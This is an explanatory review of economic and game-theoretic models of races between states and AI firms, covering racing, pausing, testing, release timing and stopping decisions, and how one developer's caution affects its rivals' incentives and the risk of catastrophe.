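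Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − *x*, whatever the other does. It also brings on the cost *c*, but only if the other country is on the baseline path. Suppose *x* is 0.3 and being first is worth 0.8 more than being second. The better chance of being first is then worth 0.16. If *c* is below 0.16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is above 0.16, each wants to do what the other does. One country's restraint doesn't cause the other to accelerate in either case, because the model assumes that a single accelerating country does all the harm.

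In the pause-or-race model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on who wins. The two states are competing to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work, and four quantities describe their situation:

- the capability gap Δ between leader and laggard
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (winner takes all)
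- the cost *C* of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1
- technological uncertainty σ

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone gets a boost equal to 0.15 of capability, because racing sets the safety level *s* to 0.85 and pausing sets it to 1. In practice σ measures luck. Roussel and colleagues present it as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but one of the two states always wins in their formulas. A σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10 in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues.

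A state switches from racing to pausing once *C* is high enough. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ. The switch comes at

- *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1 if the rival pauses
- *sW*/(1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *Q* − 1 if the rival races.

The table gives the lowest *C* at which each state pauses, assuming the winner takes all and σ is 0.1. "Any" means the state pauses even if *C* is zero.

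| Capability gap | Leader, if laggard pauses | Leader, if laggard races | Laggard, if leader pauses | Laggard, if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | any | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| 0.4 | any | any | 4.1 | 18.4 |

The model has four possible outcomes, three of which can occur between level states, depending on *C*. In "Preemption", both states race, as level states do when *C* is below 1.6. In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Level states are in this position when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9. In "Safe Harmony", the only equilibrium is for both states to pause, which for level states requires *C* to be above 8.9.

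The fourth outcome is "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. At a gap of 0.2, it occurs when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6. In that range, the leader is likely enough to win that it would rather not add to the danger. With these settings, Subversion occurs only at gaps above about 0.13, and Trust only at smaller gaps. A smaller prize or more luck lowers the *C* at which the laggard also pauses. At a gap of 0.2, that threshold drops from 3.6 to 2.2 if *W* falls to 0.7, and to 1.6 if σ doubles.

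In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, the laggard in Subversion would have raced even if the leader had not paused. No capability gap, prize, amount of luck or safety level in this model produces a laggard that races only because the leader paused. Adding 1 to each of the laggard's two limits and dividing the second by the first gives *s* × exp(*B*). When this exceeds 1, any laggard that races against a pausing leader also races against a racing one. When it is 1 or less, the first limit is zero or negative, so the laggard always pauses when the leader does.

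The table also shows that a laggard at a gap of 0.4 is harder to persuade to pause than a closer one, even though it has only a 2 percent chance of winning if both states choose alike and less than 8 percent if it races alone. The only downside of racing is the added danger, and a state that will almost certainly lose adds very little. Any private cost of racing, such as the money spent on a crash programme, would make such a distant laggard give up.

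### Whose shortcuts cause the disaster

The finding about Subversion depends on a rule in the paper's appendix that only the winner's safety level affects the chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might keep developing its own system, and that this would change both the danger and the choices. A developer could also cause a disaster before anyone has won, for instance by losing control of a system it is still testing.

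Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a looser rule in which the loser's safety also counts, by up to as much as the winner's, because every developer's tests carry some risk. They find that the overall danger grows as the loser's safety counts for more. For example, when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose less safety because each gets less of the benefit of its own care.

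With equal weights in the model of Roussel and colleagues, each racing state adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, whether or not it wins. With a gap of 0.2, a winner-takes-all prize and σ at 0.1, the laggard now races against a pausing leader if *C* is below 3.1, but against a racing leader only if *C* is below 1.0. Between those values, it races because the leader has paused. The leader will pause against a racing laggard if *C* is above 2.3. When *C* is between 2.3 and 3.1, the outcome is therefore Subversion again, but this time the leader's caution causes it.

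If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is still 15 percent. But the laggard's decision to race now adds the same danger whatever the leader does, and it still improves the laggard's chance of winning more when the leader pauses. The leader's caution therefore still encourages the laggard to race, even though the harm is fully shared. So whether a leader's restraint tempts a laggard depends on whether a developer that is behind, and will probably stay behind, can cause a catastrophe by itself.

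### More developers, and a commitment to go slowly

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI's arrival. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the industry as a whole puts more of it into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

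Above a critical number of firms, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. With fewer firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firm that does it. In an account of the work by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists teach, Wioletta Dziuda explains that when others are racing, a firm may as well try to win, because it would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had taken part. Such a firm races because others do, not to exploit a rival's caution, and would presumably have no reason to continue if they all stopped.

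The critical size also matters for policies that restrict computing power or other inputs. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can make the outcome safer when there are few firms, because firms spend part of them on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices, which bind a firm to a course in advance, can improve welfare in some circumstances. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. This mechanism predicts that visible caution encourages rivals to be cautious. It goes beyond a model in which each side chooses once without seeing the other's choice, because competitors must learn of the commitment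 and believe it before choosing their own speed.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* puts a condition on that prediction. In its model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. Every lab's research adds to a hazard that all of them share, whether or not that lab wins. A lab that avoids catastrophe keeps a basic stake in its business, and the winner of the race also gets a prize. If the labs start out equal and one holds back slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the stake, where *N* is the number of labs, and speed up when it is less. With two labs, the rival always slows down. For the rivals to slow down, the prize must be more than 3 times the stake with three labs and more than 8 times with four.

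When one lab holds back, each of the others becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to be more careful. But if there are three or more labs, the contest among the others also becomes more even, which gives them a reason to cut corners, because extra speed makes the most difference in an even contest. A larger prize strengthens the incentive to be careful.

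The paper's main scenario has three labs, a prize of exactly 3 times the stake and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if all of them race. These settings are illustrative, not estimates. With them, slight restraint by one lab has no effect on the others, but drastic restraint slows them. If one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if a rule held all three to the same low share. If the first lab cuts its share only to 10 percent, its rivals fall only to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 68 percent.

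Those results assume that the labs start out equal. For unequal labs, the paper's payoff formula implies that if the prize is 3 times the stake, a lab with more than a one-in-three chance of winning slows down when a rival slows slightly, while a lab with a smaller chance speeds up. Even in a two-lab race, the laggard's chance may be below one in three, in which case it speeds up when the leader slows slightly.

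## Models of deploying now or waiting to learn more

A developer can also be careful by delaying a system it could already deploy, so that it can keep testing and learn more about the dangers, even though a rival may deploy first. Models in which each side picks its safety level once leave this out, because nobody in them learns anything along the way. A rival that knows the testing will take a long time may hurry because it could deploy first, but it may also take its time because nobody is about to beat it.

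### A laggard that waits or gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a risky technology, such as a new military use of AI. Each state's knowledge stands at level 1, 2 or 3. Every period runs as follows:

1. Each state sees both states' levels.
2. Both choose, at the same moment, whether to wait or deploy. A state at level 2 can deploy a level-2 version or a weaker level-1 version that it understands better.
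3. A deployment wins the race, causes a disaster or achieves nothing. If both states deploy, the more capable version gets the first chance, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. If the race is still on, each state has a fixed chance of rising one level.

A version of the technology at the limit of a state's knowledge is more dangerous than one a level below. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and wins safely. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing lowers a state's payoff by the enmity *e*, which is between 0 and 1. The length of the race does not affect payoffs.

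Suppose both states are at level 2. If they wait until one of them masters the technology, each has an even chance of losing, so each expects to lose *e*/2. Let *p* be the chance that deploying the weaker version settles the race, by victory or disaster, and *d* the chance that it causes a disaster. Deploying it is worthwhile if *pe*/2 is greater than *d*. Otherwise both wait, and the race ends safely.

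A laggard at level 1 has no safer version to fall back on. It deploys only if losing would be very bad and its technology has a fair chance of working.

The next table applies the model's rules to a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1, using settings mostly from one of the paper's charts. In any period, the weaker version gives a state at level 2 a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. It gives a state at level 1 a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of rising a level.

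| Enmity | Leader | Laggard | Chance that the race ends in disaster | Same chance if the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | waits | waits | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | waits | waits | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5 | deploys weaker version | waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.9 | deploys weaker version | deploys weaker version | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard deploys even though it is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. Losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster, so a small chance of winning outweighs a larger chance of disaster. If its chance of winning were 1 percent instead of 3, it would hold back.

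This is why the risk can fall when a capable laggard catches up. At level 2, it can deploy the same weaker version with a 1 percent chance of disaster instead of 11 percent, and still have a fair chance of winning. The paper suggests that third countries might make such a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. But it cautions against treating this as a general rule and suggests that reducing enmity may work better.

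### What a patient leader does to the gamble

The laggard in the last row of the table gambles against a leader that is already deploying. Suppose the leader instead commits to testing until it has mastered the technology, unless the laggard catches up first. If a disaster counts as a loss of 1, the laggard's expected losses are then as follows.

| | Laggard waits | Laggard gambles |
|---|---|---|
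| Leader deploys the weaker version | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Leader keeps testing | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The laggard gambles if the leader deploys but waits if the leader keeps testing. Further testing gives the laggard time to catch up, so waiting no longer means almost certain defeat. If the leader tests instead of deploying, the chance of disaster falls from 41 to 3 percent, and the leader's expected loss falls from 0.51 to 0.24. In this case, the leader's visible caution is a strategic complement to the laggard's.

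However, the leader must be able to commit to not deploying the weaker version. Once the laggard is waiting, the leader would do slightly better by deploying it, and a laggard that expected this would gamble. The laggard also needs enough time to catch up. If both states were almost sure to rise a level every period, the leader would master the technology first, and the laggard would gamble whatever the leader did. A laggard in a hurry for other reasons, such as a shortage of money, might gamble too, but the model doesn't include impatience.

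Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether players race. The catastrophe would harm a player equally whether it had deployed or waited, so it cancels out of the decision. Tan's model concerns a race already under way, in which each player assumes its rival is accelerating. But if the rival is visibly still testing, a player's own deployment may be the only source of danger, and the catastrophe no longer cancels out.

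### Safer technology and more reckless deployment

People sometimes respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, which is known as risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed* contains a strong form of it. One of the paper's charts holds enmity at 0.3 and varies the chance that a state causes a disaster when it deploys the most capable version it can.

When that chance is above about 20 percent, there is an equilibrium in which the leader and the laggard both wait, and they deploy the weaker version only if they draw level. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits, but the leader deploys the weaker version, and states that are level deploy their strongest version. Below about 17 percent, both states immediately deploy the most capable version they can.

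With the chart's settings, cutting the danger of a full deployment from 25 to 15 percent raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4 to about 16 percent. This happens because states that would have waited now deploy the safer technology. Even if the danger of a full deployment fell to 6 percent, the race would still end in disaster slightly more than 6 percent of the time.

A laggard may hold back because its own system is too dangerous. If the leader publishes what it learns during a long testing period, those findings could make the laggard's system just safe enough to gamble with. This risk qualifies Bostrom's support for openness about safety techniques. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it can be better to withhold partial advances until the research can reduce the danger substantially. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be deploying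 their riskiest versions already, in which case any improvement in safety helps.

### Learning from a rival's release

A developer that waits may also learn from what happens to its rival's product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this in *AI Safety and Competition* with two equal firms and two periods. Each firm's AI system may be unsafe, and the two systems may share flaws because developers build them in similar ways.

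A firm can deploy in the first period, and everyone then learns whether its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, the firm pays for the harm and withdraws it. A firm that waits tests its system privately. The test never flags a safe system but may miss an unsafe one. In the second period, the waiting firm decides whether to enter, knowing its own test result and whatever its rival's release revealed. If the rival deployed a safe system first, the rival keeps more than half the market.

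Under the paper's formulas, a firm can react in opposite ways to a rival that waits. In both cases below, a firm with the whole market earns 1 per period from a safe system and loses 1 from an unsafe one. Two firms in the market at once split the profit or liability equally.

| | Good test, partly shared flaws | Weaker test, fully shared flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a system is unsafe | 55% | 57% |
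| Share of unsafe systems the test catches | 100% | 70% |
| Correlation between the systems' risks | 0.5 | 1 |
| Market share kept by a lone early deployer | 70% | 60% |
| Rival waits: payoff from deploying | 0.252 | 0.118 |
| Rival waits: payoff from waiting | 0.287 | 0.070 |
| Rival deploys: payoff from deploying | 0.237 | 0.145 |
| Rival deploys: payoff from waiting | 0.222 | 0.172 |

With the good test, each firm wants to do what the other does. A firm that deploys an untested system loses 0.10 on average in the first period if it is alone in the market (0.45 − 0.55), but only 0.05 if it shares the market with its rival. There is also a 33 percent chance that both systems are safe, in which case deploying early instead of late is worth an extra 20 percent of the market. That advantage is worth about 0.065 on average, which is enough to outweigh the loss of 0.05 but not the loss of 0.10.

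There are two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and another in which both deploy. Each firm would earn more if both waited, but neither wants to be left behind. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both deploy a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". If one firm publicly announces a long testing period and its rival believes it, the rival no longer has that fear and also waits.

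This effect depends on the size of the early deployer's advantage. With the other settings unchanged, a firm deploys regardless of what its rival does if a lone early deployer keeps more than about 81 percent of the market, and waits regardless if that share is below about 65 percent.

The result also depends on how liability works. Unlike the fixed private cost in the invented race, the cost of an unsafe release halves when the rival is also in the market, so a firm risks more by releasing first.

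With the weaker test and fully shared flaws, a firm deploys because its rival is waiting. If the rival had deployed, the firm could have watched and entered without risk only if the system proved safe. But if both firms wait, their only source of information is a test that misses 30 percent of unsafe systems, and deploying first is better than relying on it.

A firm that announces a long testing period in these conditions pushes its rival into releasing an insufficiently tested system. The firm that waits then gets its safety information from what happens to its rival's customers. It also earns more (0.172, against 0.118 for the firm that releases first), so each firm would like to be the first to commit to caution.

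With the other settings unchanged, the rival also waits if the test catches more than about 81 percent of unsafe systems. A careful developer could therefore do some good by sharing its testing methods, because a better test makes waiting more useful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does give a reason to be wary of sharing partial safety fixes, which make immediate deployment less frightening.

Choi and colleagues give a more general condition, assuming that the two periods count equally and that an unsafe system loses as much as a safe one earns. Suppose a firm whose own test finds no problem would still deploy after seeing its rival's system fail. Then it has little to learn from the rival's release, and it never deploys merely because the rival is waiting. The rival's deployment can only make it more likely to deploy. A rival's caution can therefore lead a firm to deploy only if the firm would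 trust the rival's experience over its own test.

In the same setting, neither firm deploys early if the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73 percent. Below that level, the firms may deploy earlier or later than would maximize their joint profit. Deploying later may still be good for everyone else, because the firms pay for only part of the harm. The model also assumes that a firm can undo its mistake by withdrawing the product, so it fits faulty commercial systems better than catastrophes.

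### Release dates and the fear of being beaten

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked preliminary and incomplete, models only the choice of release date and leaves out testing and learning. In the model, two equal firms each develop a system that becomes better and safer with time, at a diminishing rate. The firm that releases first gets the larger share of the market, and profits are worth less the later they come.

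In Qi's main example, the firm that releases first gets 70 percent of the market. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when its system has reached 91 percent of its maximum quality. A firm with a rival will release as soon as 70 percent of the market with a poor product is worth as much as 30 percent with a good one later. This happens at time 0.38, when quality is 32 percent of the maximum. Waiting any longer would give the rival a reason to release first.

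Qi concludes that both firms release at time 0.38, but the paper's payoffs don't support this. If both released then, they would split the market and earn 0.15 each, whereas either could earn 0.21 by letting the other go first and releasing at 2.40. The payoffs instead support one firm releasing early and the other following much later.

Qi argues in the preprint that mandated waiting periods backfire. Under such a rule, a firm must announce that its system is finished and then wait a fixed time before releasing it, without improving it further. According to Qi, firms will announce earlier by the length of the waiting period, so they will release on the same date as they would have without the rule, but with worse systems.

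This result doesn't follow from the model either. The waiting period delays both the early and the late firm's profits by the same amount, so it doesn't change which position is better at any given moment, as the preprint's appendix shows. The firms therefore announce at 0.38, the point at which they would have released without the rule, so quality stays the same and release comes later. Qi acknowledges that a waiting period improves quality if firms may keep working on their systems during it. The preprint is therefore poor evidence that mandatory testing periods make a race more reckless.

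Its analysis of voluntary commitments is sounder. Each firm publicly promises not to release before a certain date. The firms ignore the promises if they aren't credible, but if they are credible and breaking them would bring a penalty, both firms can delay release until as late as 2.40 and earn 0.36 each.

Qi considers only promises by both firms, but the same payoffs show what happens if only one firm is bound to wait until 2.40. Its rival can't be beaten to market before then, and the rival's product keeps gaining value with time, so the rival does best to release just before 2.40 instead of at 0.38. The rival earns 0.50 and the careful firm earns 0.21, which is what each firm would have earned without the promise. The rival exploits the other firm's caution by taking most of the market, but with a far better and safer system. It would wait just as long if the careful firm had stopped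 for good.

In this model a rival rushes because it fears losing its place, so a credible promise of a long testing period reduces that fear. With a third firm in the race, one firm's promise would do much less to prevent rushing, because the two that had promised nothing would still fear each other. The promise must also be hard to break. Once the rival is waiting until just before time 2.40, the careful firm would like to release slightly earlier still, and a rival that suspected this would go back to rushing. Qi cites Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause as a sign that such promises are hard to keep under competition.

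## Models in which a developer stops for good and the rival sees it

A developer that shut down its development for good couldn't go back on its caution as Qi's careful firm might. Fudenberg and Koh study such a decision in *Racing to Ruin*. Two equal firms advance at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop. Neither can restart, an assumption that Fudenberg and Koh defend in their revision of August 2026 on the ground that rebuilding teams and infrastructure may cost too much. (Their later *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* lets firms slow down and speed up again.)

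### The gain from going on and the risk of losing everything

A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A firm that has stopped developing keeps selling what it has built, but its profit falls if its rival continues. As long as either firm is developing, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the more advanced firm's technology, and it falls to zero once both have stopped, because developing the technology is dangerous but using it is not. It is as if disaster struck at some unknown level of technology, so that the only danger lay in going beyond the highest level reached so far.

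A firm whose rival has stopped keeps going as long as its proportional gain exceeds the hazard rate. The proportional gain is the rate at which further progress raises the firm's profits in percentage terms.

In the invented race with private harm, the laggard weighed its gain against a fixed loss. Here a disaster takes everything a firm has, so a firm made richer by its rival's restraint also has more to lose.

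In one of the paper's examples, two firms divide a market according to their technology. With these settings, a lead of 1 unit gives a firm 73 percent of the market. A firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows by about 10 percent with each unit of its own technology. Its proportional gain from advancing is 0.1 plus its rival's market share, because the rival's share is what it can still win. When the firms are level, this gain is 0.6. The hazard starts at 0.2, grows by about half with each unit of technology, and matches that gain at a technology level of 2.75.

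### Why neither firm passes the lone survivor's stopping point

That level of 2.75 is the ceiling, the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had just stopped there too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees instantly when the other stops, neither goes past the ceiling in any equilibrium. They work backwards from the case in which only one firm is still developing.

Suppose a lone survivor reaches the ceiling after its rival has stopped there or earlier. If the two are level, the survivor's proportional gain is no larger than the hazard, by the definition of the ceiling. If the rival is further back, the model assumes that the gain is no larger than it would be if they were level. The model also assumes that the gain falls relative to the hazard as a firm advances, so the survivor stops at once.

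Suppose both firms are still developing at the ceiling and plan to go beyond it. If either stopped there instead, its rival would see this immediately and, as the only firm still developing, would stop too. The danger would be over, and the two firms would stay level. A firm that continued would do best if its rival stood still, since a rival that also advanced would take some of its profit and might prolong the danger. Even then, the firm would do better to stop. Each firm therefore prefers to stop, so neither goes beyond the ceiling.

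Fudenberg and Koh note that the same reasoning works for more than two firms. Each firm that stops at the ceiling knows that the others will see it stop and that the last firm remaining will want to stop.

The technology will also always advance at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point, which is 1.23 in the example. The last firm still developing has at least as much to gain from progress as that firm would, because its own rival is at or beyond the starting point.

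### Why a firm that stops early still falls behind

Below the ceiling, when one firm stops, the remaining firm's gain is still larger than the hazard, so it continues and takes the lead. With the example's numbers, the two firms end up as follows.

| One firm stops at | The other stops at | Market share of the firm that stopped first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.23 | 23% |
| 1 | 1.80 | 31% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 41% |
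| 2.75 | 2.75 | 50% |

The remaining firm exploits its rival's caution but also stops earlier because of it. If neither firm stopped early, both would continue to 2.75. If one stops at 1, the other stops at 1.80, because it has already won most of the market and has less to gain from further risk.

A firm may stop early to make its rival stop sooner. Suppose market share depends twice as strongly on technology, so that a lead of 1 unit gives a firm 88 percent of the market. The ceiling rises to about 4.3, but the formulas then give an equilibrium in which one firm stops at about 2.8 and the other at about 3.2. The firm that stops first accepts 30 percent of the market in return for ending the danger sooner. For each unit earlier that it stops, its rival stops about three quarters of a unit earlier.

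With the original settings, stopping early isn't worth the lost market share, so both firms stop together at 2.75. According to the August revision, this is the only possible outcome if and only if a firm would rather stop at the ceiling than be the first to stop at any lower level.

These results depend on the assumption that a rival's progress never reduces a firm's proportional gain from its own progress. The assumption holds in the example because a rival that advances takes market share, leaving the firm more to win back. It could fail in a market where a firm far enough ahead can lock in customers, because each further step would then gain the firm more when its rival is far behind.

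Suppose, for instance, that a firm's proportional gain is 0.6 minus 0.1 times its rival's technology level, with the same hazard as before. For two firms at the same technology level, the gain then equals the hazard at 1.84. But a firm whose rival stopped at 1 would continue to 2.29, and one whose rival stopped at 0 would continue to 2.75. The earlier one firm stopped, the more risk the other would take, and a lone survivor might go past the old ceiling. Anyone relying on the paper's result would first need to check which pattern fits the AI industry.

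The model also has no laggard, because the two firms are level until one stops. If a leader stopped while ahead, a laggard could presumably catch up without danger, since the leader had already covered the same ground safely. The laggard would face the lone survivor's choice only after catching up.

### When the second firm adds to the danger

In the conclusion of the July version, Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a firm just behind the frontier adds almost as much to the hazard of a disaster as the leader does. If one firm stops, the hazard then falls for the firm that continues, and they conjecture that stopping first might embolden a rival to race for longer.

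The August revision drops this conjecture from its conclusion. An appendix to both versions proves that if firms see each other's stops instantly and the hazard rises with the number of active firms, no equilibrium takes the technology past the point at which a lone developer, facing only its own hazard, would stop. The proof does not settle whether one firm's stop can make its rival go further than it otherwise would.

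A calculation with constant rates suggests that the conjecture needs a stronger condition. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, and the hazard is 0.3 with one active firm and 0.6 with two. By continuing, the firm adds 0.3 to the hazard, whether its rival has stopped or will keep going regardless. The gain of 0.5 is larger, so the firm continues in both cases.

The rival's stop can change the firm's decision if two active firms are more than twice as dangerous as one. With a hazard of 0.9 for two firms, continuing beside an active rival adds 0.6, which is more than the gain, while continuing alone still adds only 0.3. The firm would then race only if its rival had stopped. The race in which a disaster required both developers to cut corners is an extreme case.

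The danger might also persist after everyone has stopped, for instance if the most advanced system remains in use. Stopping then keeps the hazard from rising but doesn't remove it. A firm continues as long as its proportional gain exceeds the slope of the hazard divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. The discount rate measures how much the firm values present over future profits. With the example's hazard and a discount rate of 0.1, that ratio never reaches 0.4, so a lone firm with a constant gain of 0.5 would never stop. The same firm would stop at 2.29 if the danger ended with development. If the danger persisted and the firm had a rival, the rival's caution would not influence it. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as having nothing left to lose, because a firm already facing severe risk has little future profit to protect.

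### When news of a stop arrives late

If a firm stops at the ceiling and its rival sees this instantly, the rival has no time to pull ahead. If detection takes time, the firm that stopped loses ground and remains exposed to disaster until its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh model this lag as random, with a detection rate ω, which is the chance per unit of time that the rival detects the stop. The average lag is therefore 1/ω.

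They work through a case with constant rates:

- The discount rate *r* is 0.1.
- The hazard *λ* is 1 while either firm is developing, so a disaster comes after one period on average.
- A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α* of 0.5.
- Its rival's progress lowers its profit at a rate *β* of 0.25.

The hazard exceeds the gain from progress from the start, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop immediately. (The paper also requires *r* to be larger than *α* − *β*, which these numbers don't satisfy, but every value below is finite.)

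If both firms stop now, each keeps its current profit for good. At a discount rate of 0.1, that is worth 1/0.1, or 10 times current profit. If both race forever, each firm's profit grows at 0.25, the difference between *α* and *β*, but the hazard and discounting reduce its value at a combined rate of 1.1, so racing is worth 1/(1.1 − 0.25), or about 1.18 times current profit. If one firm stops and the other never does, the stopper's profit shrinks at 0.25, so stopping is worth 1/(1.1 + 0.25), or about 0.74 times current profit.

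A firm that stops first, against a rival that will stop as soon as it hears, gets something in between. It earns its current profit while it waits, and at rate ω it moves to the safe outcome worth 10 times whatever its profit is by then. The value of stopping first is

(1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω).

Stopping is worth as much as racing forever, 1/0.85, when 0.85 + 8.5ω = 1.35 + ω, which gives ω = 1/15. Below that rate, neither firm gains by stopping if each expects the other to race until hearing of a stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Both firms stopping at once is also an equilibrium, but nothing in the model ensures that they choose it.

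At a rate of 1/15, the news takes 15 periods to arrive on average, while the race ends in disaster after an average of one period. The news therefore has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before the disaster. Stopping first is still worthwhile because a safe future is worth much more than continuing the race. In general, the threshold is *rα*/(*λ* − *α* + *β*), so when the hazard is higher, firms are willing to stop first even if the news arrives more slowly.

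When the detection rate is above 1/15, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, but each would prefer the other to stop first. At a detection rate of 1, a firm gets 4.7 if it stops first and 6.9 if its rival stops first and it follows once it finds out. Both firms may therefore hold out for a while, each hoping the other will stop.

Faster news reduces the reward for holding out. At a rate of 10, the two values are 8.9 and 9.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the technology overshoots the ceiling by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average lag. With these numbers, their bound applies at rates above about 18. At a rate of 100, it limits the average overshoot to 0.18 periods of development and the chance of disaster to about 16 percent.

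### Doubt about whether the rival would ever stop

So far, each firm knows that the other would stop if it saw good reason to. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that either firm may be "crazy", meaning that it never stops, whatever it sees. They call the ordinary type "rational". Trust is the odds that a rival is rational, so trust of 0.09 means a probability of about 8 percent. The August revision calls trust "perceived rationality".

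Rational firms can stop together at an agreed moment, without either having seen the other stop. Alternatively, one can stop first and the other can follow when it learns of this.

If two firms have agreed to stop together, each is tempted to keep developing until it has confirmation that its rival stopped. If the rival is the type that never stops, a firm that keeps developing until then gets 1.18 instead of 0.74, because it hasn't fallen behind. If the rival did stop, delaying is worth (1 + 10ω)/(0.6 + ω), since the delaying firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 while the hazard and discounting together reduce its value at a rate of 1.1. That is less than the 10 it would get by stopping on time, because the disaster may happen before confirmation arrives.

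Waiting is thus a kind of insurance against being the only one to stop. Its price is the extra danger during the detection lag, and faster detection makes it cheaper. The price is 10 − (1 + 10ω)/(0.6 + ω), which simplifies to 5/(0.6 + ω). The benefit is 1.18 − 0.74, or 0.436 before rounding. A firm is willing to stop on time if

trust × 5/(0.6 + ω) ≥ 0.436.

With trust at 0.09, this holds only up to a detection rate of about 0.43. Above that, each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. If both wait, neither stops, so neither has a stop to confirm.

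The remaining hope is that one firm will stop first. A firm is willing to do so if

trust × [(1 + 10ω)/(1.35 + ω) − 1.18] ≥ 0.436.

With trust at 0.09, this requires a detection rate of at least about 1.79. The next table gives the value of each course of action at three detection rates, averaged over the two types of rival. In the row for waiting, a rational rival stops at the agreed moment.

| Course of action | Rate 0.3 | Rate 1 | Rate 3 |
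|---|---|---|---|
| Stop together as agreed | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Wait for confirmation | 1.45 | 1.65 | 1.79 |
| Stop first | 0.88 | 1.07 | 1.27 |
| Race forever | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

When confirmation arrives at a rate of 0.3, it is so slow that a firm does better to stop on time than to wait for it. At a rate of 1, waiting is better, so the agreement fails, but confirmation is still too slow to make stopping first better than racing. At a rate of 3, a firm would rather stop first than race forever.

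At detection rates between 0.43 and 1.79, which correspond to average lags of about 2.3 to 0.56 periods, both firms race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium. Joint stopping is possible at longer lags, however slow the news is, because in the August revision trust of 0.074 is enough at detection rates below 0.25.

Even above a rate of 1.79, firms don't go back to stopping together. It becomes possible for one to stop first and the other to follow, but each may still wait for the other to stop. Fudenberg and Koh give an upper bound on the chance that two rational firms race forever. The bound is close to 100 percent just above a rate of 1.79, about 50 percent at a rate of 5, and 30 percent with instant detection. In some equilibria one firm reliably stops first, so the chance of racing forever is zero.

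### Free-riding on verification

In these models, faster detection of a rival's stop does harm before either firm has stopped, while each waits for the other. A rational firm that sees its rival stop always stops too, so faster detection doesn't tempt it to race for the lead, and the two firms' levels of caution are not strategic substitutes. A comparison of how firms respond to careful and fast rivals would therefore miss the effect.

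The size of this effect depends on how likely both firms are ever to stop. With trust at 0.09, both are rational in only 0.7 percent of races. In the rest, at least one firm keeps racing regardless, so a disaster happens. Losing joint stopping therefore raises the chance of disaster only from 99.3 to 100 percent. Even that increase is not certain, because the firms might also have raced forever at the slower detection rates.

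The same formulas give a much larger effect when the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1 and a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit at a rate of only 0.05. Firms that give each other a 60 percent chance of being rational can then stop together at detection rates up to 0.36, but neither will stop first until the rate reaches 0.79. The chance of disaster is 64 percent if they stop together at rates up to 0.36, and 100 percent at rates between 0.36 and 0.79.

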